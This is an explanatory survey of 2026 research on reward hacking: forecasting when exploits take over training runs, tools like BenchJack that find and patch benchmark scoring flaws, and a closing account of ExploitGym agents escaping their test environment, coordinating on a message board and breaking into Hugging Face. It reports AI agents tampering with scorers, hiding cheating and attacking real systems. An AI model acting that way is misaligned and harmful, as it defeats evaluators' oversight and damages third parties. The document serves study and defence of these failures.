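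Fuzzing is an established way to find software bugs by running a program on many generated inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applied it to the verifiers used in reinforcement learning. Ray wrote verifiers with deliberate but realistic bugs, generated various kinds of wrong answers, and compared each verdict with that of a stricter version of the same verifier.

The buggy verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong mathematics answers, 87% of the wrong commands to software tools and 56% of the wrong programs. The strict versions accepted none of them. Ray then added the strict checks one at a time to see which mattered most. In mathematics, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the wrong answers accepted from 100 of 120 to 28, and a tighter numerical comparison removed the rest. A widely used open-source checker, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all 10, the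 right number appeared in the text but not as a marked final answer.

Ray also let simple search programs learn from the buggy verifiers' rewards. The programs found an exploit within two queries in 94 of 100 mathematics trials and 98 of 100 tool-command trials. But they chose from a fixed pool of answers that already included exploits. A language model has to write the exploit itself, and it may do so once in ten answers or once in a million. Ray acknowledges that the results do not estimate how often a trained model would exploit the bugs.

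Propensity hardly matters for a bug that is easy to fix, and fuzzing is enough. It matters when a developer has to choose between repairs or decide whether a flawed judge is safe to use. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their survey that the damage from a verifier's error depends less on how often the error occurs than on whether the model can find and reproduce it.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) took basic Python problems whose tests were known to miss bugs and drew 16 solutions to each from an untrained model. Zhang then measured what share of the passing solutions failed a much larger set of tests. This share closely predicted which problems would later reward wrong programs in training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

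However, the model did not learn to exploit those problems. The share of rewards that went to wrong programs did not grow over 400 steps. The wrong programs contained ordinary bugs rather than one repeatable trick. On the problem that produced the most of them, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. When wrong and correct programs in the same group both passed, they earned the same reward, so training did not favor the wrong ones. A flaw can therefore be rewarded often from the first step without coming to dominate a run.

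### Exploits that come with good answers

Every pattern in Lyu and colleagues' experiment replaced the answer, and the researchers' detectors ignored any response that contained a boxed answer or real mathematical work. Other exploits appear alongside honest work, and a model's propensity to produce them can rise for reasons that have little to do with the judge's flaw.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained a model with an arithmetic verifier that accepted any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model added it to mostly correct working, and its accuracy levelled off lower than with a verifier without this flaw. When the word was "python", the model wrote code with an invented output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. In further runs with three-word phrases, initially rare phrases could still spread if they tended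 to appear in correct answers, but they faded away if they tended to appear in wrong ones. An exposure score measured before training would underrate the rare phrases that spread.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found something similar with judges that score open-ended writing. They gave a judge one known bias at a time and trained a model against it. On instruction-following tasks, the model began to exploit a bonus for particular words at step 116 but a bonus for self-praise only at step 478. Early in training, the favoured words were slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones, while self-praise was more common in bad answers. Two of the eight combinations of bias and task led to no hacking, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the rarity of the favoured behaviour. That explanation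 fits the exposure account, but the difference in timing suggests that a forecaster also needs to know whether a behaviour is more common in good answers or bad ones.

### The model without planted habits

In the three control runs, which used the most vulnerable judge and hard problems but no planted patterns, the model exploited nothing in 300 steps. In a separate check with Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge, the original model produced only five cheating answers in 76,800. The main result is therefore about which habit becomes dominant once a model has several, and the experiment gives little evidence about how a model acquires such habits in ordinary training.

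The effect of the planted dose is less certain than the ranking results. In the core runs, none of the patterns planted at 0.3% reached onset, compared with 2 of 112 at 1.2% and 7 of 112 at 4.0%. This trend narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056).

A model's natural propensities might matter more in larger runs. If a training step contained 25,000 answers, a model that cheated as rarely as the original Qwen model would still cheat in nearly three of them. But each answer also has less weight in a larger step, so the danger level of 1.92 probably applies only to runs of roughly this design. The choice of model may also matter. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. In one of those studies, a Llama model hacked little even after training on examples that included hacks, while two Qwen models began hacking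 within 100 steps.

The method also needs a list of patterns to start from. If a known pattern never appears in the 4,000 sampled answers, its exposure is at most about 0.19 with 95% confidence, far too low for it to come first in these runs. This limit doesn't apply to an exploit the detectors can't recognise, because it could appear in the sample many times without anybody counting it.

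## Predicting when reward hacking will take over a training run

A developer can know about an exploit and still be unable to remove it. Complex training environments are hard to rid of exploits, and a model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it cheating may learn to hide the cheating instead of stopping. The developer can still end training before the exploit takes over, or choose settings that delay it, but both require forecasting when that will happen. *SimHack*, a simulator developed at Google Research, makes this forecast before the training run begins.

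The researchers forecast the onset of hacking, which they define as the first training step at which at least half of the model's sampled answers are hacks. If a run never reaches that point, they record its last step as the onset. They predict a distribution of onsets because runs with identical settings can have different onsets. One run may happen to sample a few hacks early and reinforce them, while another samples none for many steps.

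The distribution depends on the training recipe, which consists of the starting model, the problems and their order, and settings such as the number of answers per problem and the learning rate (how far each step changes the model).

### How the simulator works

The simulator represents the language model only as probabilities. For each training problem, it stores how likely the model is to give a correct answer, a hack, or anything else, such as a wrong answer or code that doesn't run. The starting values come from answers the model writes before reinforcement learning, 1,024 per problem in the main experiment.

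A simulated training step then goes as follows:

1. The simulator takes the problems that the recipe schedules for that step.
2. It draws answers at random from each problem's three probabilities. If hacks have a probability of 5%, for example, 16 answers include at least one hack 56% of the time.
3. It compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the other answers to the same problem, as GRPO does.
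4. It updates the probabilities for every problem, including problems that were not in the step.

The update works on "shifts". A problem's hack shift is the change since the start of training in the logarithm of the ratio between hacks and other answers, and correct answers have a shift of their own. Leaving out a smoothing term, the rule is

new shift = shift + η × (A × shift + b),

where η follows the learning rate, and A and b depend on the answers just drawn. A strengthens or weakens a change that is already under way, and b adds a new one. Suppose a problem starts with 20% correct answers, 1% hacks and 79% other answers. If the hack shift reaches 3 and the shift for correct answers stays at 0, hacks become about 20 times as likely relative to the rest. Once the three probabilities again add up to 100%, the model hacks about 17% of the time.

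Hacking can also spread from one problem to another. Each problem has one set of numbers for how strongly its rewarded answers affect other problems, and another for how strongly it responds to theirs. The researchers fit these numbers to the behaviour recorded in earlier training runs, then freeze them. Simulating a new training recipe many times gives a distribution of onsets. *Simfluence* (Guu, Webson and colleagues, 2023) used a related simulator to predict how a model's error on one example changes as it trains on others.

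*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) shows why it matters how many problems the same exploit works on. Li and colleagues trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted one wrong answer to each. They kept the verifier's error rate fixed and varied how many problems shared a wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. Training cut this to 2.5% when every problem had its own wrong answer, but the average was 16% when all the problems shared one. A shared wrong answer is rewarded on every problem. If a wrong answer is accepted on only one problem, training makes it less likely each time the model tries it on another. The effect disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the model.

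The ten runs with a fully shared wrong answer ended between 2% and 56%. At three times the learning rate, all ten amplified that answer. An exploit that works on every problem, such as tampering with the tests, should therefore spread more easily than the scattered bugs in Zhang's Python experiment, which never took over.

### Ten small runs against eight larger recipes

The researchers recorded 325 training runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters (0.6B and 4B), which produced more than 19 million answers and took about 9,000 GPU-hours. Each run used programming problems with one of two known loopholes. In 305 runs, the prompt mentioned a test function without showing it, and the model could earn full reward by writing a lenient version of its own. In the other 20, a program needed to pass only the examples printed in the prompt, so the model could hard-code their answers.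 A separate set of tests showed which programs really worked.

For the main test, the researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6B model with the test-function loophole, all using one recipe. They then predicted onset for eight recipes with the 4B model. These recipes differed in the order of the problems, the number of answers per problem and the learning rate. The researchers checked the predictions against ten real runs of each recipe. For comparison, they also used five of the ten runs to forecast the other five, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

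| Measure | Simulator | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Average loss on early onsets (lower is better) | 0.079 | 0.083 |

The simulator can be more accurate than five real runs of the same recipe because the median of five runs is noisy, while the simulator can run each recipe 100 times. Its errors were evidently smaller than the noise in five real runs. With more real runs, the median would probably be as accurate as the simulator.

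Both methods had zero error on the recipe with the lowest learning rate, probably because hacking rarely or never reached 50% and the onset was therefore recorded as the last step. Without this recipe, the simulator still has the lower average error, at 12.9% compared with 26.9% for the real runs.

The last row of the table matters most to someone deciding when to stop a run. It shows scores for estimating the step by which the earliest fifth of runs have reached onset, with late estimates penalised more than early ones. The simulator scored barely better than five real runs, and it scored worse on three recipes. The evidence is therefore stronger for using the simulator to compare recipes than for using it to choose a safe stopping point.

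The ten small runs took about 133 processor hours in total, compared with 49 for one run of the 4B model. This excludes the roughly one million answers that the 4B model wrote to set the starting probabilities, about 20 times as many as it writes in a typical training run. Generating answers takes less computation than training on them, though, and a developer has to do it only once for each starting model.

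### Changing the order of the problems

The researchers also designed new problem orders by hand to delay hacking, and used the simulator to choose four of them. They compared these in real training with four simpler orders: random, easy problems first, and the problems most prone to hacking first or last. Hacking began 96.6% later on average with the chosen orders. Across all eight orders, predicted and actual onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79.

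The delay did not reduce learning. The share of correct, honest answers before onset was 4.7% higher (relative) with the chosen orders. It's less clear how much the simulator contributed, because people had already designed the candidate orders to delay hacking. Real runs of the orders the simulator rejected would help to answer this.

Developers often train on easy problems first, but in these runs hacking took over earlier with that order than with many others. The researchers suggest that this order concentrates hard problems late in training, when correct answers are rare and there is little to reinforce besides hacks. This fits the judge study, where models exploited the judge only on hard problems.

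More answers per problem can also make onset earlier, because a rare hack is more likely to appear and earn a reward. But the researchers measured onset in steps, and a step with 64 answers per problem contains four times as many answers as a step with 16, so an earlier onset does not necessarily mean the model wrote fewer answers before it.

The fitted numbers can also be used to identify individual problems that may spread hacking. In the hard-coding runs, the highest-ranked problem had an answer that listed the outputs for three inputs and returned zero for everything else. Ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass the examples were more common at first, but hard-coding came to dominate. Training without the highest-ranked problems would test the ranking more directly.

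### Why the two forecasting studies seem to disagree

*SimHack* reports that the initial hacking rate does not determine onset. One starting model hacked more often than another before training, yet took much longer to reach 50%. In the judge study, by contrast, doubling a pattern's exposure (the rewards per step it was expected to earn at the start) roughly halved the time to onset. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, the rank correlation between exposure and onset was −0.84.

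Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers varied. Lyu and colleagues varied the two factors in exposure and kept the learning rate and the number of answers per problem fixed, so any effect of exposure on the onset of reward hacking had a good chance of showing up.

The eight recipes in the simulator's main test, however, all began with the same 4B model and so with the same propensity to hack. Six of them also used 16 answers per problem, so an exposure score would be the same for all six and couldn't rank them. It would correctly predict an earlier onset for the recipes with 32 and 64 answers, since the number of answers is part of exposure.

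The studies also define onset differently. Lyu and colleagues recorded it once successful use of a pattern had risen by five percentage points, whereas the simulator's target is 50% of all answers. A lower threshold leaves less time for the recipe to affect the outcome. Wang and colleagues tried 12 combinations of thresholds on each of their runs. Depending on the combination, onset ranged from step 301 to step 443 in one run, but only from step 460 to step 466 in another.

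Even in the judge study, starting rates were not enough to predict takeover, since patterns with high exposure never took off on easy problems. When exposure did predict onset, the estimates were rough. For one run, the central estimate was step 82, with a 90% range of step 44 to step 153. Exposure seems most useful for ranking exploits under one recipe, and the simulator for ranking recipes that share one exploit. Scoring both methods on the same runs would show how much the simulator adds.

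### Prime Intellect's planted words

The AI company Prime Intellect varied both the starting frequency and the task in small, cheap experiments. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a Llama model with one billion parameters trained for 100 steps and received a hidden reward for using a particular word. When the task was to write a story about an ancient forest, the results were:

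| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

The words took over in the order that exposure would predict, but their speeds differed less than it would predict. "Forgotten" was 25 times as common as "copper" at the start but took over only about four times as fast. The starting frequencies of the rare words are also uncertain. All six percentages match whole numbers of stories out of 640, which suggests that "Tuesday" had appeared in just one story. By step 100 it was in 47.7% of stories and still rising. Prime Intellect concludes that any frequency above zero is unsafe.

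In another experiment, the hidden word was "silver" and the task was to write a short text that followed rules, such as using only lower-case letters. The prompts and the hidden reward stayed the same, but the scoring of the rules changed. "Silver" appeared in half of the answers at step 38 when a text had to follow every rule to score at all, at step 58 when the score was an average over all the rules, and at step 77 when the average covered only seven of them. When only the easiest rule counted, this happened at step 47.

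Prime Intellect explains this as competition between the two rewards. If the model can still improve its task score, much of the training signal goes toward doing so. If the task is impossible or the model already gets the maximum score, differences in reward between answers come mainly from the hidden word. Hacking therefore took longest on tasks of moderate difficulty.

In the judge study, by contrast, easy problems were safe because cheating on them meant giving up a reward that the model would usually have earned honestly. Easy tasks don't offer that protection here, because the model can add the word "silver" to a good answer and earn extra reward.

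A rule meant to block an exploit can make it worse. When Prime Intellect banned the letter "v", which "silver" contains, the model hacked more. The ban had made a high task score unattainable, so the hidden reward mattered more. When a prompt told the model not to write about metals, hacking began at step 41 instead of step 64. Prime Intellect suspects that mentioning metals made "silver" more likely.

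These comparisons use one reported onset per setting. In the *SimHack* data, excluding the recipe with the lowest learning rate, the median onset differed by 27% on average between two groups of five runs with the same recipe. The environments are different, but a gap of a few steps between two single runs probably means little, while the gap between steps 38 and 77 is more credible.

### A weaker model's runs and a stronger model's future

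In the main test, runs of a 0.6B model predicted the behaviour of a 4B model. This partly loosens the requirement that a shadow agent match the optimizer's capability. The small model's runs showed how training changes behaviour, but the forecast still needed starting probabilities from the 4B model itself.

The small model also has to be able to use the exploit. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* compared models of different sizes in the same flawed coding environment. By the end of training, the hacking rate was 8% for a 1.5B model, 48% for a 7B model and 65% for a 14B model. A forecaster with only the 1.5B runs would have had few hacks to learn from and might have concluded that the environment was fairly safe.

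That research also includes a way to forecast hacking once a run has begun. At intervals during training, the researchers showed the 14B model solutions that cheated and asked whether each was correct, whether a limited test would accept it, and why. The share of solutions for which the model answered all three questions correctly passed 35% about 40 steps before hacking became frequent. When the model was hacking less than 5% of the time but scored high on these questions, its hacking rate 20 steps later averaged 37%.

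The current hacking rate can also understate the risk. After 80 steps of honest reward, the 14B model hacked only 3% of the time. When the flawed reward returned, hacking became frequent within 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run. A forecaster could not have told from the 3% rate alone that the model had already learned the exploit.

*SimHack* is not a shadow agent, because it does not search for exploits. It learned its update rule from runs in which models used a known exploit and training rewarded them for it. These runs took place in a test environment, much like the trial run that Biddulph proposed. Forecasting the timing here required first letting a smaller model use the exploit, because a list of exploits from a search does not include how quickly training spreads each one.

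The results do not show that runs with one loophole can forecast another. The headline figures cover only the test-function loophole, and the researchers fitted the simulator separately for the hard-coding one. They also tested only Qwen3 models with at most 4 billion parameters. The target recipes drew on the same pool of problems as the earlier runs, and the simulator has no fitted numbers for problems outside that pool.

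The simulator's largest gap is unknown loopholes, because it can track an exploit only if a detector labels it as a hack. Any answer the detector misses is labelled "correct" if the program passes the full tests and "other" if it does not. Answers labelled "other" have no direct influence on the simulated updates, even when the real environment rewards them. A new exploit in that category could therefore spread through a real training run while the simulated run showed no hacking.

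## BenchJack and the search for flaws in AI benchmarks

BenchJack, a tool from the University of California, Berkeley, searches for the kind of unknown loophole that SimHack can't track. It examines the benchmarks that companies use to measure AI agents and works out how a model could score highly on them without doing the tasks.

An agent benchmark gives a model tasks, lets it use tools such as a command line or a web browser, and automatically checks each result. The score is usually the share of tasks that pass. In SWE-bench, for example, the model receives a description of a real bug in a public software project and writes a patch. The evaluation software applies the patch to a copy of the project in a container, runs the project's tests there, and reads the results from that container. Because the patch is code that runs alongside the tests, it can change the reported results instead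 of fixing the bug.

Models already cheat on benchmarks without being told to. The makers of IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed it scored 81.4% on SWE-bench, but the model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' stored history. Zhong and colleagues cite a test by the evaluation organisation METR in which OpenAI's o3 cheated in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks.

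In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed incidents like these and sorted their causes into eight classes of flaw:

- The agent and the scoring software share an environment, so the agent can interfere with the scoring.
- The agent can reach the correct answers.
- The scoring software runs code that the agent supplies.
- A language model acts as the judge and may treat the agent's answer as instructions.
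- The check matches words too loosely.
- The scoring logic has gaps, such as not counting a crashed check as a failure.
- The scoring software relies on files or test results that the agent could have forged.
- The agent has permissions it doesn't need, such as full control of its container.

### How BenchJack works and what it found

BenchJack directs a coding agent, which was Anthropic's Claude Code in the experiments, through three stages. The agent first reads the benchmark's code and maps the evaluation, including every point where model output enters the scoring. It then checks the benchmark against the eight classes, with help from ordinary code-scanning tools, and lists each flaw with its location, its severity and the tasks it affects. Finally, it writes an exploit and improves it until the score stops rising.

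The exploit has to go through the official evaluation and can use only the information and actions available to a model taking the test. It can't alter the benchmark beforehand. These rules exclude cheating by the people who run the test, which fixing the scoring could not prevent.

Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten benchmarks in areas such as programming, web browsing and desktop use. It reported 219 flaws and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, where the exploit worked on 300 of 903 tasks. Most flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark, so the total is a poor measure of risk. One flaw in the shared scoring software can matter more than dozens in individual tasks.

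A search like this can also underestimate how exploitable a benchmark is. The Berkeley team's earlier exploit agent scored 73% on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks (Buntz, 2026, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*). BenchJack scored 100% on it about a month later.

### Repairing the benchmarks

Wang and colleagues next had Claude Code patch each benchmark. The original exploits almost stopped working, but when BenchJack searched again, it often found new ones:

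| Benchmark | Tasks hacked before patching | Tasks hacked by a new search after one round of patches |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 100% | 6% |
| OSWorld | 100% | 8% |
| AgentBench | 33% | 15% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100% | 23% |
| NetArena | 99% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80% |
| SkillsBench | 90% | 90% |
| Terminal Bench | 100% | 95% |
| MLE-bench | 99% | 99% |
| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% |

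Whether the patches held depended mostly on where the scoring took place. If the agent and the scoring software shared a container, the agent could usually replace whatever the patch relied on. SWE-bench Pro did better than the similar SWE-bench Verified because its patched version interpreted the test results outside the agent's container and cut off network access.

The researchers continued with the four benchmarks at the top of the table. After three rounds of patching, BenchJack could hack fewer than 10% of the tasks on each, and none on WebArena or OSWorld. The paper's summary describes this as a fall from near 100% on all four, although AgentBench started at 33%.

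### What "fully patched" means

WebArena and OSWorld are fully patched in the sense that BenchJack found no further exploits in them. Claude Code both attacked and patched the benchmarks, so any exploit it couldn't find would have survived. The loop also had no step to confirm that honest solutions still passed, so a benchmark that rejected every answer would also have had a hack rate of zero.

The June 2026 study by Zhong and colleagues dealt with both problems. Their repair loop uses three agents: a hacker that tries to pass the check without doing the task, a fixer that patches the check, and a solver that attempts the task honestly. The loop keeps a patch only if the solver passes. The hacker gets up to three attempts per round, and the loop ends when all three fail or after ten rounds. Fixers working on different tasks can share patches.

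Gemini 3 Flash made the repairs, and the researchers tested them with stronger models that had taken no part. Some of these models received descriptions of publicly reported exploits that people and other AI systems had found. On KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate with these known exploits fell from 62% to 0%, and Claude Opus 4.7's success rate without hints fell from 61% to 0%. On 77 Terminal Bench tasks, the success rate of known exploits fell only from 50% to 39%.

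In a weaker version of the loop, the hacker couldn't read the scoring code and the fixers couldn't share patches. This loop stopped after two rounds because its hacker had found nothing more, but Claude Opus 4.7 still succeeded in 61% of its attacks, the same rate as before the repairs. When the hacker could read the code, Opus's rate fell to 0% even without shared patches. BenchJack also reads the code, so its result on WebArena and OSWorld is probably more reliable than the weaker loop's, but an independent attacker would still have to confirm it.

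The solver also mattered. On KernelBench, the researchers replaced it with a single reference solution to save computation. The fixer then blocked the standard way of submitting a program. Nobody noticed because the reference solution didn't use it, and the final check rejected every honest attempt by both test models. After another repair, the check accepted 98% of honest attempts by Gemini and 92% by Opus, and the attacks still failed. On Terminal Bench, where a solver took part throughout, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76% to 65%. Wang and colleagues give no such figure for their patched benchmarks.

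Some tasks can't be repaired by patching the check. One Terminal Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times so that nobody can recover it, but from inside the container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

### Comparing the scan with what agents did

Wang and colleagues built their eight classes from the incidents they had reviewed, so confirming that the classes covered all those incidents was not a forecast. They acknowledge that they did not show leading models using BenchJack's exploits in normal runs, and that some of the exploits might be hard for models to create.

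The closest thing to a test is *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, September 2026), a system that looks for flaws in a benchmark's task files and then records whether an agent uses them. Hao Wang and Dawn Song worked on both BenchJack and BenchShield.

Zheng and colleagues drew 456 runs with complete records from more than 31,000 public runs and had people label them. They found 419 separate episodes of reward hacking in 314 of the runs (69%). The sample includes runs in which researchers had deliberately encouraged hacking, so 69% is not the rate at which agents normally cheat.

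The researchers then ran both tools' scans on the same task files, five times each, with BenchJack's exploit-building stage switched off. They compared the findings with the routes that agents had taken. An agent's route often combines several flaws, so the table gives two measures. The first is the share of routes for which a scan flagged every type of flaw involved. The second is the share of individual flaws for which the scan also named the exact channel the agent used.

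| Benchmark | Complete routes, BenchJack | Complete routes, BenchShield | Exact channels, BenchJack | Exact channels, BenchShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawsBench | 94% | 100% | 56% | 78% |
| SkillsBench | 25% | 88% | 27% | 67% |
| Terminal Bench 3 | 23% | 77% | 16% | 43% |

These figures are a form of recall. BenchJack did worst on Terminal Bench 3, which is the closest case to a real forecast because it came out in July 2026, two months after the BenchJack paper. The high scores on ClawsBench mean less because its 12 tasks are variants of one environment.

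BenchJack had earlier passed 90% of SkillsBench tasks by cheating, but its scan found only a quarter of the exploits that agents used there. A single exploit that works on every task is enough for a high score, and agents may use many others, so a high score doesn't mean that the search has found most of what agents will use.

Zhong and colleagues argue that a searcher is unlikely to miss exploits that a model from its own generation would use, because the two have similar training and abilities. The comparison between BenchJack and BenchShield suggests that a capable searcher isn't enough. Both scans used Claude Opus 5, but they differed greatly because BenchJack directed the search through a fixed catalogue of flaws, while BenchShield traced how information and control could pass from the agent to the final score.

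BenchShield's advantage may be smaller than it looks. The researchers had to translate BenchJack's classes into their own categories before comparing the two scans. BenchShield also flagged more types of flaw per task on Terminal Bench 3, which may explain part of its higher recall, and the researchers report no precision for either scan.

Scans of task files also can't find flaws in software outside those files, even with a better catalogue. In one SkillsBench task, based on the game Civilization VI, an agent discovered that the software controlling its container accepted commands from inside the container. This software was part of the system that ran the benchmark and appeared in none of the task files. The agent used it to put its answer in a folder where it had no permission to write, but the check rejected the answer, so the agent gained nothing. A far more serious attack, described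 in the next section, began with agents cheating on a security benchmark called ExploitGym.

### Why a flaw does not mean an attempt

Even a complete list of flaws would not show which agents will use them. One task in Zheng and colleagues' collection asks the agent to work out which billing records belong to the same customer. One agent did this from the records, while another found the hidden answers in a public copy of the benchmark and converted them into the required format. Both received full marks, and a scan of the task would have produced the same result for both.

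The flaws that made hacking possible generally existed before the run began, but agents usually started with legitimate work. The median first attempt to cheat came 60% of the way through a run, and the median first success came at 76%. The researchers estimate that in roughly a fifth of episodes, the agent acted on a supposed weakness that had no effect on the check and that an accurate scan would not have listed.

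Agents seem to cheat more when the honest work is harder. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 models tasks with shortcuts available and never mentioned exploits in the prompts. On the standard tasks, hacking rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, although all the models faced the same flaws. Harder versions required more honest work but offered the same exploits, and the rate rose for every model. It rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the second change is too small to be reliable on its own. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

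A scan like BenchJack's is therefore relevant only to the false-positive rate in the exposure formula. A forecaster still has to measure propensity in ordinary runs on tasks of similar difficulty.

That requires a reliable record of which runs involved cheating. BenchShield's second part produces one by logging what the agent changes, what the check reads and where the score comes from. Zheng and colleagues tested it on 50 honest runs of tasks that contained a flaw. It correctly labelled 37 as exposed but not exploited, wrongly labelled three as cheating, and gave no verdict on the other ten. It did not label any of the 60 deliberate exploit runs clean. A language model that had only the task, the transcript and the outcome was right 36% of the time on a separate sample of 40 runs.

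A benchmark's builders can often repair a flaw without knowing whether anyone would have exploited it. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, stricter checks and tighter file access cut the average hacking rate from 6.5% to 0.8% and barely changed the task success rate. Zheng and colleagues estimate that running the check in a separate environment would remove most exploits that rely on seeing hidden files or tampering with the scoring. No form of isolation they studied helped when a check treated a failure as a pass or tested for the wrong thing.

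### Releasing the tool

Wang and colleagues have published BenchJack's code, along with a version that runs inside ordinary coding agents. Benchmark builders can use it to check a benchmark for flaws before releasing it, but the researchers acknowledge that others could use it to cheat on public leaderboards or attack the computers that host benchmarks. They recommend that builders find and patch the flaws early, and they believe that publishing the tool does more good than harm.

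The case for releasing the tool is fairly strong. It runs on commercially available models, and a scan cost about $2 to $6 per task in Zheng and colleagues' tests, so keeping the code private would not have stopped someone determined to cheat. Zhong and colleagues make a similar argument for releasing 3,632 records of successful hacks, which they produced with public models.

The case for publishing working exploits is weaker. The BenchJack paper includes them for all ten benchmarks, along with ways around the first round of patches. On six of the ten, those patches left more than half of the tasks hackable. Other researchers can use the exploits to check the results, but until the builders redesign those benchmarks, the exploits also spare anyone who wants to cheat most of the work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* describes plans for a more limited release, with some of its grading software and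 hidden test data available only under an access agreement.

Some of the flaws create risks beyond false scores. In AgentBench, for example, the flaw that let BenchJack change the results could also have let an agent take control of the computer running the evaluation. BenchJack's exploit only changed scores, and the researchers ran their experiments on an isolated machine.

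## When agents searching for exploits attacked real systems

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had told to build exploits in a sealed test environment escaped and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were not shadow agents, because OpenAI was measuring their hacking ability and had not asked them for a list of flaws. But they worked under the conditions a capable shadow agent would need: strong models, few restrictions and copies of real software to attack. The incident is therefore the main test so far of whether such a search stays confined to the copies.

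### What ExploitGym measures

The agents were working on *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Its 898 tasks use real flaws in ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the core of the Linux operating system. The agent receives the program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It must run its own code on the target and retrieve a secret string called a flag. A second agent then reads the record of the attempt and rejects it if the first agent used a different flaw to get the flag.

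The researchers switched off the models' safety filters to measure the most the models could do. Without filters, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120 tasks, with two hours for each. With OpenAI's default filters on, it couldn't take any action in 88.2% of cases and made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. OpenAI (2026) gave the same reason for reducing refusals in its own ExploitGym runs.

The published results contained a hint of what would happen in July. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, 90 of them without using the intended flaw. Some agents decided that the intended flaw was useless and searched for new ones. Wang and colleagues also warned that some of the tasks might be impossible.

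### From a request for help to an attack

According to the technical report that OpenAI published after the incident, the trouble began in May, during training, when agents started leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software packages. In one of the first notes, an agent asked for a file that it needed for its task and could not reach. By the end of the month, some agents had used the server to get onto the internet.

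On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym took administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on call decided the run could continue. After the server failed on July 4, OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the flaws it knew about and restarted the evaluations on July 7. Agents reached the internet again within a day.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the following days. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI and had access to the records of about 1,300 agents, including their written reasoning.

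OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. On July 8, one of them concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for help where other agents could find it. Within hours, more than 50 agents were using the same place as a message board, and about 1,200 had used it by July 13. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, divided up work and appointed coordinators.

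About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They left the test environment through previously unknown software flaws, used login credentials that people had exposed online, and exploited further flaws to enter the company's systems. At the height of the attack on July 11, more than 90% of the agents active on the board took part. Many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on July 12, probably because something outside the board ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

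About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with its cybersecurity filters off.

OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, copied four private code repositories and read some private data. They also used exposed accounts at four other services and broke into a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal. On July 19, agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, which set off the alert that led to the discovery. On July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems, OpenAI connected its agents to that attack. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

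### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

OpenAI first said, on July 21, that the models had broken in to get test solutions. Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. About 60% mainly wanted to understand or reach the scoring software, and about 30% mainly wanted to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI's later technical report gives the same explanation as its first account, though it also describes agents trying to hide their cheating from the scorer.

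These motives are hard to separate. Of the 100 agents, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records, and an agent might want a record to see how the scorer had treated it. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, classified the agents, and the investigators had no time to check its work closely. Still, many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution, so solutions are unlikely to have been their main goal.

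The agents were also wrong about how they would be scored. Within hours of setting up the board, they worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without attacking the target. They did not simply submit it, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a judge to check how they got it. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had not implemented this check, so the agents could have received full marks just by submitting the flag.

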